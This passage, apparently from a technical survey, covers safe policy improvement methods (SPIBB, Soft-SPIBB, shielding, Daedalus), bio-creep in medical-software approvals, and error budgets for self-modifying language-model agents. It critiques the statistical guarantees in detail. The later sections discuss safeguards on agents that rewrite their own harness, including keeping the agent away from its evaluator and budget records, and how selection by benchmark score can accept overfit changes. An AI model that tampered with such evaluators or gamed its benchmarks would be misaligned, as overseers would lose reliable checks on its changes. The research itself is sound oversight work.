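Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard. Even for one fixed policy, finding the environment in which it compares worst with the baseline is NP-hard, because both policies must be evaluated in the same environment. Their approximation treats the estimates for the baseline's own actions as exact. The baseline then performs equally well in every environment in $\Xi$, which leaves a standard worst-case problem that computers can solve quickly. The approximation is reasonable if the baseline always takes the same action in a given state, since the logs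 then contain many examples of that action.

They tested the approximation on a simulated website and on a battery that buys and sells electricity. It improved on the baseline even when data were scarce, and did best in most cases. Trusting the estimated model completely could produce a policy much worse than the baseline. The battery results average only five runs, however. Laroche and colleagues also point out that if the baseline takes every action at least some of the time, the approximation treats every estimate as exact.

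### Copying the baseline's rare actions

Laroche and colleagues' own method, *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB), avoids the hard optimisation. The user chooses a threshold $N_\wedge$, and an action counts as rare in a state if the data contain it there fewer than $N_\wedge$ times. The algorithm then improves the policy in the estimated model:

1. Start from the baseline and compute the estimated value of each action in each state.
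2. In each state, keep the baseline's probabilities for the rare actions and give all the remaining probability to the frequent action with the highest value.
3. Recompute the values under the new policy and repeat until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate the second step with one state and four actions. They also give a variant that may lower the probability of a rare action below the baseline's, but never raise it above.

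| Action | Estimated value | Data | Baseline | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Rare | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Frequent | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Frequent | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | Rare | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An ordinary algorithm would always take action 4, which has the highest estimate. SPIBB keeps the probability of action 4 at 0.2, because its estimate comes from too few visits, and moves the probability of action 2 to action 3. This raises the average estimated value from 2.6 to 3.0. The variant also drops action 1, which raises the average to 3.2, but it does this on the basis of an unreliable estimate and lacks SPIBB's proof of safety.

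### Eight million visits for each action

Let $\pi$ be the policy that SPIBB returns, $\hat M$ the estimated environment and $V_{\max}$ an upper limit on the size of any return. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy falls short of the baseline in the true environment by at most

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big[\rho(\pi,\hat M) - \rho(\pi_b,\hat M)\big].$$

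The first term limits the estimation error, and the bracket is the gain that the model predicts. (The paper's main text prints the logarithm outside the square root, a slip that the appendix corrects.)

The proof treats the baseline's rare actions as part of the environment, so the system chooses only among frequent ones. Because the baseline produced the logs, they show what tends to follow a frequent action, including any rare actions the baseline takes next. As a result, the estimated performance of the baseline, and of every policy SPIBB may choose, differs from the true performance by at most half of the first term. At worst, the estimate is too high by that amount for the new policy and too low by that amount for the baseline, so the predicted gain exceeds the true gain by the whole first term.

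Take 25 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.95$, returns between 0 and 1, $\delta = 0.05$ and a tolerated loss of 0.1. For the case where the data contain every action often enough, Laroche and colleagues derive a sufficient count from the work of Petrik and colleagues:

$$N_\wedge = \frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta} \;\approx\; 8.2 \text{ million}.$$

That is 8.2 million visits for each action in each state. The constant in SPIBB's theorem is twice as large, so the theorem would require 33 million visits if the model predicted no gain. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a smaller constant is enough but have not proved it.

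Their experiments mostly use thresholds between 5 and 20. At $N_\wedge = 20$ the first term is 128, although no policy could lose more than 1, and the term falls below 1 only after about 330,000 visits. Part of the excess comes from the factor $2^{|S|}$, which allows for every possible set of next states, but without it the example would still require 2.7 million visits. Most of the rest comes from dividing by $\zeta^2$ and $(1-\gamma)^2$. The dependence on $1-\gamma$ is still much milder than the exponential growth with run length that can occur with importance sampling.

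### Results with thresholds of 5 to 20

Copying the baseline on rarely tried actions has no useful guarantee at these thresholds, so the experiments show only how well it works as a rule of thumb. The first test was a five-by-five grid in which each move went in the intended direction 75 per cent of the time. The baseline's performance was 0.4, and the best possible was 0.6. Laroche and colleagues tested several dataset sizes between 10 and 10,000 trajectories, with 100,000 runs at each size and a fresh dataset for every run.

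Ordinary optimisation in the estimated model improved on the baseline on average, but its worst 1 per cent of runs were far below the baseline, even with fairly large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even a large dataset might contain only one or two examples of them. If one of those actions happened to slip towards the goal, the model gave that result a probability at or near 1. SPIBB can't exploit such accidents, and its worst 1 per cent of runs stayed at or above the baseline, except for slight losses with low thresholds and only 10 trajectories.

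The variant without a guarantee did better than SPIBB, both on average and in the worst runs. A likely reason is that a reasonable baseline seldom takes bad actions, so rare actions tend to be worse than average and dropping them usually helps. A second experiment supports this explanation. When a random policy collected the data, rare actions were no longer likely to be bad, and SPIBB slightly outperformed the variant. Both still beat their competitors, although SPIBB's theory assumes that the baseline collected the data. With thresholds of 10 or less and at most 20 trajectories, neither was completely safe.

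One method that Laroche and colleagues compared with SPIBB was High Confidence Policy Improvement with the t-test. They tried values of $\delta$ from 0.1 to 1 and found the best compromise at $\delta = 0.9$, a nominal confidence of only 10 per cent. At that setting the method was nearly safe, but less effective than SPIBB on large datasets. Their version also computed bounds on the test data for eleven mixtures of the baseline and a learned policy and returned the mixture with the highest bound, which reintroduces the multiple comparisons problem. The comparison is therefore between two rules of thumb and provides little evidence about the original method's guarantee.

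Two other competing methods were pessimistic in different ways. One, a worst-case method, chose the policy with the best performance in the least favourable environment. That policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were most plentiful, and ignored the goal. The other, which Petrik and colleagues had also described, subtracts a penalty of $\kappa/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ from each reward. It worked very well on average at $\kappa = 0.003$, but at 0.002 it behaved like ordinary optimisation, and at 0.004 it avoided the goal. A user with only a fixed dataset couldn't find such a narrow range by trial and error, because each trial would require running the policy.

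Laroche and colleagues then generated random environments with 50 states and baselines of varying quality. When the baseline was poor, almost any change helped, and ordinary optimisation beat SPIBB on small datasets. Only SPIBB and its variant avoided serious losses in the worst 1 per cent of runs when the baseline was already close to optimal, a harder test that the Mountain Car experiments lacked.

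The last test used a simulated helicopter with continuous position and speed, so it never visited exactly the same state twice. Laroche and colleagues replaced the counts with *pseudo-counts*, in which each recorded use of the same action counts for less the farther its state was from the current one. They used a neural network to estimate the action values and trained 300 policies for each threshold and dataset size.

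Without SPIBB, the network's policies were much worse than the baseline on average, and the worst tenth received the lowest possible score. With SPIBB, average performance improved at any threshold of 1 or more, and the worst tenth also beat the baseline at thresholds of 8 or more. The theorem covers neither neural networks nor pseudo-counts. The result also depends on a distance measure that suits the task. Nearby positions in the air need similar thrust, but two patients with similar measurements may need different drugs.

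### An error budget and a failed safety claim

A fixed threshold treats nearly equal amounts of evidence very differently. With $N_\wedge = 10$, SPIBB can't change the probability of an action seen nine times but can change that of an action seen eleven times without limit. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with an error budget $\epsilon$ for each state:

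$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big| \;\le\; \epsilon .$$

Here $e(s,a)$ measures uncertainty and is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$. Suppose it is 0.05 for two frequent actions and 0.5 for an action with a hundredth as many visits, and the budget is 0.11. Moving all the probability from one frequent action to the other uses at most 0.10, which is within the budget. Moving probability from a frequent action to the rare one uses 0.55 per unit, so the algorithm may move at most 0.2.

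Nadjahi and colleagues described this method, Soft-SPIBB, as provably safe. Their first theorem applies only if, in every state, the new policy's actions have an average estimated value at least as high as the baseline's, assuming the system follows the baseline afterwards. Their algorithms ensure this only if they stop after one round of updates. The second theorem doesn't need this condition but assumes that uncertainty doesn't grow too fast along a run. After any action, the average uncertainty at the next step, if the baseline chooses the next action, must be at most $\kappa$ times the current uncertainty, for some $\kappa$ below $1/\gamma$.

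*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that even simple problems violate this assumption. Suppose a state has one action, which leads to either of two final states with equal probability. After 100 visits to the first state, each final state has had about 50, so its uncertainty is about $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ times as large as the first state's. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the assumption allows a factor of at most 1.05. More final states produce a larger factor, so there is a counterexample for every discount factor above zero. Scholl and colleagues also examined the random environments that Nadjahi and colleagues had used as a benchmark. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption everywhere.

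The second theorem therefore gives no protection in practice, although at least two later works had repeated the safety claim. The failure concerns the proof, but Soft-SPIBB still did better than the original SPIBB in Scholl and colleagues' benchmarks, including in the worst 1 per cent of runs.

Their repair adds the missing condition to every update. In each state, the new policy's actions must have at least as high an average value as the baseline's, judged by the average returns recorded after each action. They use recorded returns because the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality applies to averages of independent outcomes, and they saw no way to apply it to values computed from an estimated model. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every state then satisfies

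$$V_\pi(s) - V_{\pi_b}(s) \;\ge\; -\frac{\epsilon\, G_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a return. The proof uses the performance difference lemma from the analysis of conservative policy iteration. The added condition makes the new policy's estimated advantage at least zero in every state. The budget limits the estimation error to $\epsilon G_{\max}$ per step, and the discounted steps add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

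This bound has no factor of $2^{|S|}$, but it still needs a lot of data. Scholl and colleagues tested it on a simulation with 25 positions and five actions, in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall. The baseline's performance was 29.5 and the best possible was 43.1. They set $\epsilon = 0.01$, which guarantees a performance of at least 21.5. With a million recorded steps, the worst 1 per cent of 10,000 runs averaged 32.1. Measuring uncertainty with the empirical Bernstein bound raised this to 35.4. No run fell below the guaranteed performance, so the guarantee was probably looser than necessary. The theorem also assumes independent returns, but this test measured them along one long trajectory, so they overlapped.

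The original SPIBB would have needed about 2.1 million visits to each state-action pair for the same guarantee. Scholl and colleagues give 1.8 million, but that figure corresponds to $\delta = 0.95$, not 0.05. They left the original SPIBB out of the test because it would have returned the baseline.

When they tuned the algorithms for performance instead, they set $\delta$ to 1, which removes even the nominal guarantee. In these benchmarks, methods that penalise uncertain actions did best on average, and methods that restrict changes to the policy did best in the worst 1 per cent of runs when data were scarce. The best of the SPIBB family was a version of Soft-SPIBB that counts only increases in the probability of uncertain actions against its budget. Like the variant of the original SPIBB, it has no proof of safety.

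### When the baseline is unknown

SPIBB copies the baseline's probabilities, so it needs them as input. A hospital usually has records of what its doctors did but no formula for how they decided. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) estimate the baseline from the same data used to train the new policy. If doctors gave a drug in 30 of 40 recorded visits to a state, the estimated probability is 0.75. For a state with no recorded visits, every action gets the same probability.

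If the original algorithm tolerates a loss of $\zeta$ with error probability $\delta$, the version with an estimated baseline tolerates

$$\hat\zeta = \zeta + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3\,|S|\,|A| + 4\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}}$$

with error probability $\delta + 2\delta'$. Here $n$ is the number of trajectories, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and the user chooses $\delta'$. With 25 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.95$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\delta' = 0.01$, keeping the extra loss to 0.1 takes about 25 million trajectories. The proof also treats the estimated policy as if it had generated the data, although Simão and colleagues compute the estimate from those data.

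In experiments by Simão and colleagues, estimating the baseline reduced performance only slightly, and the method clearly outperformed competing algorithms. A rough estimate is often enough because the resulting policy behaves much like the original. They also apply their result to Soft-SPIBB, but the result only carries over a guarantee that the original algorithm already has, and the unrepaired Soft-SPIBB has none.

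### Needing less data

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) addresses the data requirement by deriving tighter bounds for safe policy improvement. Another option is to use what the user already knows about the environment. In the battery experiment of Petrik and colleagues, the physics of charging was known and only the electricity price was uncertain, so the algorithm had to learn how the price moved between ten levels instead of the effects of about 1,000 state-action combinations. Every recorded price change was useful, whatever the battery was doing at the time. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) uses known structure of this kind. This can greatly reduce the data needed, but if the assumed structure is wrong, pooling the data produces wrong estimates with high stated confidence.

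### Shielding the baseline as well as the new policy

Copying the baseline is a poor safeguard if the baseline itself is dangerous. Galesloot and colleagues therefore apply their shield, which blocks risky actions, to both policies. Besides the unsafe states, the user lists the target states and the transitions that can occur at all, but not their probabilities. The algorithm then puts an interval around each estimated probability, with a margin of

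$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N(s,a)}},$$

where $\delta_T$ is the total error probability divided by the number of possible transitions. For each action, the algorithm calculates the worst-case chance of failing to reach a target without first entering an unsafe state, assuming that the system takes the safest available actions afterwards. It blocks the action if this chance is at least a threshold $\theta$.

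Suppose there are 400 possible transitions, the total error probability is 0.1 and $\theta = 0.2$. A move has an estimated probability of 0.05 of ending in a hole and otherwise leads to safety. After 100 visits the margin is 0.21, so the worst-case probability is 0.26 and the shield blocks the move. After 1,000 visits the margin is 0.07, the worst-case probability is 0.12, and the shield allows it. For an action seen only three times, the margin exceeds 1, so the shield's decision depends almost entirely on which states the action could lead to.

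The baseline's probability for blocked actions is divided equally among the allowed ones. SPIBB then improves this shielded baseline, keeping its probabilities for actions that are blocked or rare in the data.

Galesloot and colleagues ran 1,000 repetitions on each of four simulated tasks. In the largest, a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst 1 per cent of runs with the shield did better than the average run without it at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies trained on little data stayed out of the holes but also failed to reach the goal. On large datasets, the shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally well. The comparison somewhat favours the shield, because only the shielded algorithms had advance information about which states were unsafe and which transitions were possible.

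With high probability, each allowed action leaves the system able to stay within the risk threshold from that point on. The calculation does not include risks already taken, so the total risk over a run can exceed the threshold. Suppose the policy takes an allowed action with a 10 per cent chance of disaster in each of ten successive states. Every action passes at $\theta = 0.2$ because the system could act safely afterwards, yet the run avoids disaster only 35 per cent of the time. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the implementation allows the least risky ones, and the guarantee no longer holds.

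The improvement guarantee also compares the new policy with the shielded baseline, not with the user's original policy. If the shield blocks a high-reward action with a small risk, the new policy can have a lower return than the original without violating the guarantee. These experiments used SPIBB thresholds of 3 and 7 visits, which are far too low for SPIBB's own bound to limit the loss.

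## Error over a series of accepted changes

A system that keeps learning keeps proposing candidates, and each safety test adds another chance of a false acceptance. If 40 successive changes are all useless and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{40}$, or 87 per cent. A website that retrained its policy every week would test 40 changes in about nine months and, under these assumptions, adopt two useless ones on average.

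The probability of error accumulates as it does when testing many candidates in one search, but the usual remedy, a Bonferroni correction, is harder to apply because it divides $\delta$ by the number of tests, and nobody knows in advance how many updates a system will attempt. Each accepted change also affects which data the system collects next and which version the next candidate has to beat.

### Repeating High Confidence Policy Improvement

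Thomas and colleagues call the repeated form of their algorithm Daedalus, after the mythical craftsman who urged his son Icarus to be careful. It keeps a list of approved policies, which at first contains only the baseline, and repeats four steps:

1. Run the listed policy with the highest estimated performance for a fixed number of trajectories.
2. Add a fifth of them to the training set and the rest to the test set.
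3. Choose one candidate from the training set and test it on the test set.
4. If the candidate passes and its estimated performance beats that of every listed policy, add it to the list and empty the test set.

With the exact bound, each round has an error probability of at most $\delta$. The paper gives $\min\{1, 2\delta\}$ as the limit on the probability of at least one error over $k$ rounds, but this is correct only for one or two rounds. Each round can add up to $\delta$, so the limit should be $\min\{1, k\delta\}$, and the 2 is probably a mistake for $k$. For example, three independent tests that each pass a bad candidate 5 per cent of the time produce at least one error with probability 14.3 per cent, above the 10 per cent given by the printed formula. At $\delta = 0.05$, the corrected limit reaches 1 after 20 rounds and then gives no guarantee.

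In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues used a version called Daedalus2, which never empties the test set. Its tests therefore use more data in every round, whereas Daedalus has to start collecting again after each change. But Daedalus2 loses the exact guarantee, because the proof for a single test requires data that had no influence on the choice of candidate. The test trajectories from the first round help decide whether the policy changes, so they influence which policy collects the next training data and therefore which candidate comes next. Daedalus2 then tests that candidate partly on the same trajectories.

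Thomas and colleagues argue that this influence is small and that the exact bound should be conservative enough to far outweigh it. The guarantee also stays exact until the first policy change, because the baseline collects all the data up to then. The practical gain was large. In Mountain Car, with 200 trajectories and the t-test or the bootstrap, a single run of the original algorithm reached an average return of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Better policies collect data about the situations that still better policies would encounter, which tightens the bounds.

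### A chain of small permitted losses

A series of updates can make a system worse even if no test makes an error. Many approval rules require only that a new version be "not noticeably worse", which means any loss must stay within a set margin. If the margin is two percentage points and ten successive updates each lose one point, the system ends up ten points worse, though each update met the rule. Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*.

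*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019; peer-reviewed version in *Biometrics*, 2021) examines the problem for programs that diagnose patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had traditionally approved only "locked" algorithms, which don't change after approval. In 2019 it proposed letting companies deploy later changes under a protocol agreed in advance, but it left the protocol's design open.

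Feng and colleagues measured a program by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A change was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 0.05 and at least one rose. They simulated a company whose proposals each lowered one measure by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, alternating which measure fell. Each change is acceptable, but two in a row lower both measures by 0.0125.

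One protocol compared each proposal with the latest approved version, using a test at the 5 per cent level. Over 200 rounds it approved about nine changes, and sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715 and specificity from 0.787 to 0.719. Feng and colleagues' own protocols required each proposal to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. These protocols approved about one change on average, and sensitivity and specificity both finished near 0.78.

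Comparing every proposal only with the first version creates a different problem, because later changes can undo earlier gains. In a second simulation, the first version scored about 0.70 on both measures. Proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated every ten rounds between getting worse and getting better. A protocol that compared proposals only with the first version approved 42 changes, good and bad, and finished at 0.749. The protocols that compared proposals with all approved versions finished at 0.799. Daedalus has a similar weakness when the user keeps $\rho_-$ at the first policy's performance, because a later policy can then lose most of the progress without counting as an error. Its only protection against this is a comparison of estimated performances, which carries no guarantee.

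Feng and colleagues also limit statistical errors across the series. One of their protocols keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds at or below 0.2. Each new test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. The limit would therefore permit about one bad approval every 75 rounds indefinitely. An unlimited window would bound the chance of ever making a bad approval, but the used allowance would never become available again, and later tests would have almost no power. As a compromise, Feng and colleagues suggest that experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years and that an automatic protocol handle the changes in between.

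Their error control reduced sensitivity only slightly in these simulations. When every proposal was a real improvement of 0.04, sensitivity averaged 0.753 over the run, compared with 0.771 for the protocol that checked only the latest version, and both finished at about 0.80. However, the proofs assume that the patient population stays constant. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that such methods control the error rate only if the data are independent and identically distributed over the whole period. The FDA describes research on approving successive changes by reusing one central benchmark dataset. This would save a lot of data collection, but the design would have to deal with the dependence that weakens Daedalus2.

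### One error budget for every future test

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu et al., October 2025) uses $\delta$ to limit the chance that the system ever adopts a change that isn't an improvement, however many changes it tries. Each change must be a strict improvement over the version now in use, so the standard doesn't allow small losses that could accumulate.

In each test, the current version and the candidate attempt the same randomly drawn tasks, and each comparison yields a difference in score between −1 and 1. The certificate concerns the average difference over all tasks that could have been drawn. Wu and colleagues require the user to specify before testing exactly what the system would adopt. A certificate for one trained model shows that this model scores higher, but not that the learning rate used to train it would help in another training run. To certify the training procedure,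 the user must compare fresh training runs of the old and new procedures.

Before each test, the system freezes the candidate, the score and the testing rule, and reserves part of the error budget. The $k$-th test receives

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(\frac1k - \frac1{k+1}\right).$$

These amounts form a telescoping sum, so their total over infinitely many tests is exactly $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the first test may err with probability 0.025, the tenth with probability 0.00045 and the hundredth with probability 0.000005. Failed tests also count towards $k$, and the system cannot reuse their share of $\delta$. The system must not have access to the evaluator or the budget records.

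The theorem requires each test to be valid given everything that happened before it. Whatever the history, a candidate that is no improvement must pass the $k$-th test with probability at most $\alpha_k$. Let $F_k$ be the event that the $k$-th test leads to a false acceptance. Then

$$\Pr(F_1 \text{ or } F_2 \text{ or } \dots) \;\le\; \sum_{k} \Pr(F_k) \;\le\; \sum_k \alpha_k \;=\; \delta .$$

The first step uses the union bound, and the second averages each test's guarantee over all possible histories. The tests needn't be independent, so each candidate may depend on all earlier results. If the score and the distribution of tasks never change, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every accepted change is a real improvement and performance never falls.

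A user who knows the number of tests in advance can divide $\delta$ equally among them. For 40 tests at $\delta = 0.05$, each test gets 0.00125, which is more than the decreasing schedule allows from the sixth test on. The schedule is useful when the series has no planned end.

### Tests that the user can check at any time

Most tests are valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. If the user checks the result after every batch of data and stops at the first success, each check adds another chance of accepting a bad change. A test that is valid at any stopping time removes this restriction, so an obviously better candidate can pass early and the user can collect more data on a doubtful one.

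One such test works like a series of bets. The user starts with a stake of 1 and, in each comparison, bets a fraction $\lambda$ of the current stake on the candidate. If $X_i$ is the difference in score in comparison $i$, the stake after $n$ comparisons is

$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda X_i).$$

The system adopts the candidate if the stake reaches $1/\alpha$. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the expected stake never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. (For $\alpha = 0.05$, if the stake reached 20 more than one time in twenty, a user who stopped there would have an expected stake above 1.) The user may therefore check the stake after every comparison.

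*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses this test with $\lambda = 0.5$ for language-model agents that rewrite their own instructions. A task that only the new version solves multiplies the stake by 1.5, a task that only the old version solves halves it, and other tasks leave it unchanged. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the stake has to reach 20, which takes eight wins in a row. Under Wu and colleagues' budget with $\delta = 0.05$, it would take 10 wins in a row to pass the first test, 19 to pass the tenth and 31 to pass the hundredth.

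The choice of $\lambda$ affects only the test's power, but a poor choice can reduce it severely. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the stake tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63 per cent of the tasks on which the two versions differ. A candidate that wins 60 per cent of them is a real improvement but will usually fail the test. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues therefore divided the stake among four fractions from 0.1 to 0.75 and added up the results, which keeps the test valid.

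### What later tests cost

A smaller error probability requires more evidence. Wu and colleagues' formula for a sufficient number of comparisons, given earlier, comes from the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality and applies here with $\alpha_k$ in place of $\delta$. For example, the gain could be 0.02, the power 90 per cent and the total error budget 0.05.

| Attempt | Allowed error | Comparisons needed |
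|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 59,000 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 92,000 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 126,000 |

The hundredth attempt needs only about twice as many comparisons as the first, because the number needed depends on the logarithm of the error probability. Every attempt needs many comparisons, mainly because the gain is small. A hundred such attempts would take about 11 million comparisons, whether or not they succeed.

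These figures are sufficient but often much larger than necessary, because the inequality allows for the largest possible variation. If the two versions differ on only 10 per cent of tasks, a rough calculation based on the normal distribution gives about 2,600 comparisons for the first attempt and 8,100 for the hundredth.

Wu and colleagues show that if every test uses at most a fixed number of yes-or-no comparisons, and its chance of passing a zero-gain candidate stays within the schedule, the system will almost certainly stop accepting changes at some point, even if good candidates keep arriving. Limiting the comparisons also limits how many times more likely a good candidate is to pass than a zero-gain one. The chances of passing zero-gain candidates add up to at most $\delta$, so the expected number of acceptances over all time is finite. For tests with up to 512 comparisons, that second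 limit is $2^{512}$, so the result doesn't indicate when the changes will stop. But a system meant to improve forever under this schedule can't keep a fixed limit on the size of its tests.

### Is the budget worth its price?

In the numerical integration experiment described earlier, Wu and colleagues ran each of three acceptance rules 2,000 times for 40 rounds, at two tolerances for the error in the integrals. The first rule, screening alone, accepts any proposal that looks better on eight sampled tasks. The second, separate tests, also requires each proposal that passes screening to pass a confirmation test at the 5 per cent level, with no limit on the total error probability. The third, the error budget, uses the same confirmation test at the decreasing levels $\alpha_k$.

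| Rule | Runs with a false acceptance (looser tolerance) | Tasks solved (looser) | Comparisons per run (looser) | Tasks solved (stricter) | Comparisons per run (stricter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 | 61.0% | 320 |
| Separate tests at 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 | 61.0% | 859 |
| Error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 | 61.0% | 1,021 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 | 33.3% | 0 |

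At the looser tolerance, every run in which screening falsely accepted a change included a change that did harm. The confirmation tests prevented this but needed about nine times as many comparisons. At the stricter tolerance, no rule falsely accepted a change, so the confirmation tests only added comparisons. The error budget did not improve on separate tests at either tolerance.

A second set of simulations did show a difference. The rules again had 40 rounds, and candidates could be good, useless or harmful, in known proportions. Separate tests led to a false acceptance in 3.4 to 4.0 per cent of runs, compared with 0.15 to 0.2 per cent for the error budget. Even without a budget, the rate was far below 87 per cent, for two reasons. Only 30 per cent of candidates had no effect, and a quick screening on four observations removed about two thirds of those, so a typical run contained about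 four full tests of a useless change. Each of these tests also erred only about 1 per cent of the time, although 5 per cent was permitted.

Almost all the errors that the budget prevented were cases of accepting changes that had no effect. Separate tests adopted a harmful change in at most one run in 2,000. The budget also blocked many improvements. It accepted 5.0 good changes per run instead of 5.4 when the largest available gain was 0.25, and 0.3 instead of 1.3 when the largest gain was 0.10. In the latter case, total improvement fell by about three quarters.

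Part of this loss came from a poorly chosen betting fraction, but a better test would not have recovered all of it. By the tenth attempt, the test had a 4.6 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 0.10, and no test limited to the same 512 observations could have exceeded 14.6 per cent. The budget therefore seems most useful where a single false acceptance would do serious harm. Separate tests may be better if accepting useless changes does no harm.

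Wu and colleagues also used the full procedure to train an image classifier on ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories. In each of two rounds, they continued training from the current model at three different learning rates and chose the new model that was most accurate on development images. They then compared that model with the current one on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of about 50,000 images.

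In the first round, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws, and only the current model was right on 954. This gain of 11.9 percentage points easily passed the test at the 0.025 level, and the candidate became the current model. In the second round, the new candidate had scored 0.4 points higher on the development images, but in the test it alone was right on 401 draws and the current model alone on 405, so the system kept the current model. On 12,804 further images, the first update raised accuracy from 65.4 to 77.4 per cent, and the rejected candidate would have added only 0.04 points.

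The run shows that the procedure can accept a large improvement and then decline a negligible one. Two tests are too few to show how often it errs over a long series, and testing each change separately at the 5 per cent level would have led to the same two decisions. The revised paper treats its earlier training experiments as exploratory. In one of them, 40 proposals led to two adoptions, at rounds 6 and 21. A recalculation under assumed test conditions puts the lower bound for the second adoption below zero, so those records do not establish that it was an improvement.

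### Selection by benchmark score

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), the coding agent that edits its own code, selects versions by benchmark score and has no comparable limit on false acceptances. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out that any method that selects on measured performance, including one that keeps an archive of alternative versions, can accept changes that overfit the tests or make the system lose earlier abilities.

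ZayxShawn measured how often a simpler rule fails. Small language models solved school mathematics problems while a second model suggested changes to their instructions, and the system kept any change that raised the score on the same 40 problems. When the models' answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available, this rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. On fresh problems, 72 to 100 per cent of those changes brought no improvement, and the smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. The betting test accepted fewer than one change per run and kept accuracy about level, though each model had only three runs.

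The betting test in *PACE* limits the error for each candidate separately, so false acceptances can add up over a long run. ZayxShawn tried a correction across rounds and found it so strict that it sometimes missed the one large improvement planted in the experiment. The test also reuses its 40 problems, and the theorem doesn't cover any advantage later candidates gain from earlier results on those problems.

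The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of versions, so wrongly accepting a change does less harm than in a system that keeps only one version. A version that scores well by luck takes up search effort but doesn't erase better ones. Such a version becomes a problem if someone picks it for real use because it has the top score. Testing the top scorer once on fresh tasks would limit the chance of wrongly accepting it to $\delta$, without an error budget for every step of the search. A lifetime error budget is more useful when each accepted change is deployed immediately.

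### Two later frameworks for self-modifying agents

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds the error budget into a larger system called SEA. The agent may change its *harness* (the instructions, tools and working limits around the language model), but the model itself stays fixed. SEA computes a lower bound on the gain from each change and subtracts an allowance for how much the change shifts the distribution of rewards. It accepts the change if the result is no lower than a small negative tolerance. Because that tolerance permits slight losses, performance could drift downwards over a long series of accepted changes, as in bio-creep.

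Sengupta states that each statistical component comes from published work, but that nobody has proved the combination safe when the agent produces its own proposals and data. On 52 software-repair tasks, SEA raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another, in single runs. Sengupta left the budgeted test out of the live runs to save time, so these results are not evidence for it.

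Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, a paper first titled *Safe Harness Self-Evolution*, ask when repairing failures is worth the risk to tasks that the agent already solves. Let $Z$ be the current failure rate, $L$ the amount that better results on failed tasks add to the average score, and $d$ the average size of the change on tasks solved before. Then

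$$\text{overall gain} \;\ge\; L - (1-Z)\,d .$$

If the agent fails 40 per cent of the time and its results on solved tasks may change by 0.05 on average, $L$ must exceed 0.03. The test estimates all three quantities, allows for error in each, and accepts a change only if the guaranteed gain is still positive. If the error probabilities of all the tests in a run add up to at most $\delta$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the total improvement is at least the sum of the guaranteed gains of the accepted changes. For example, five accepted changes with guaranteed gains of 0.01 each would give a total improvement of at least 0.05 with that probability.

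This rule treats the whole permitted change on solved tasks as a possible loss. With yes-or-no scores and a permitted change of 0.05, it therefore can't approve anything once the agent succeeds more than about 95 per cent of the time, even with perfect measurements. Cai and colleagues give a second rule that instead subtracts the losses measured for each candidate, so a change that damages nothing can still pass. The second rule also needs more data as the agent improves, because the remaining gains are smaller.

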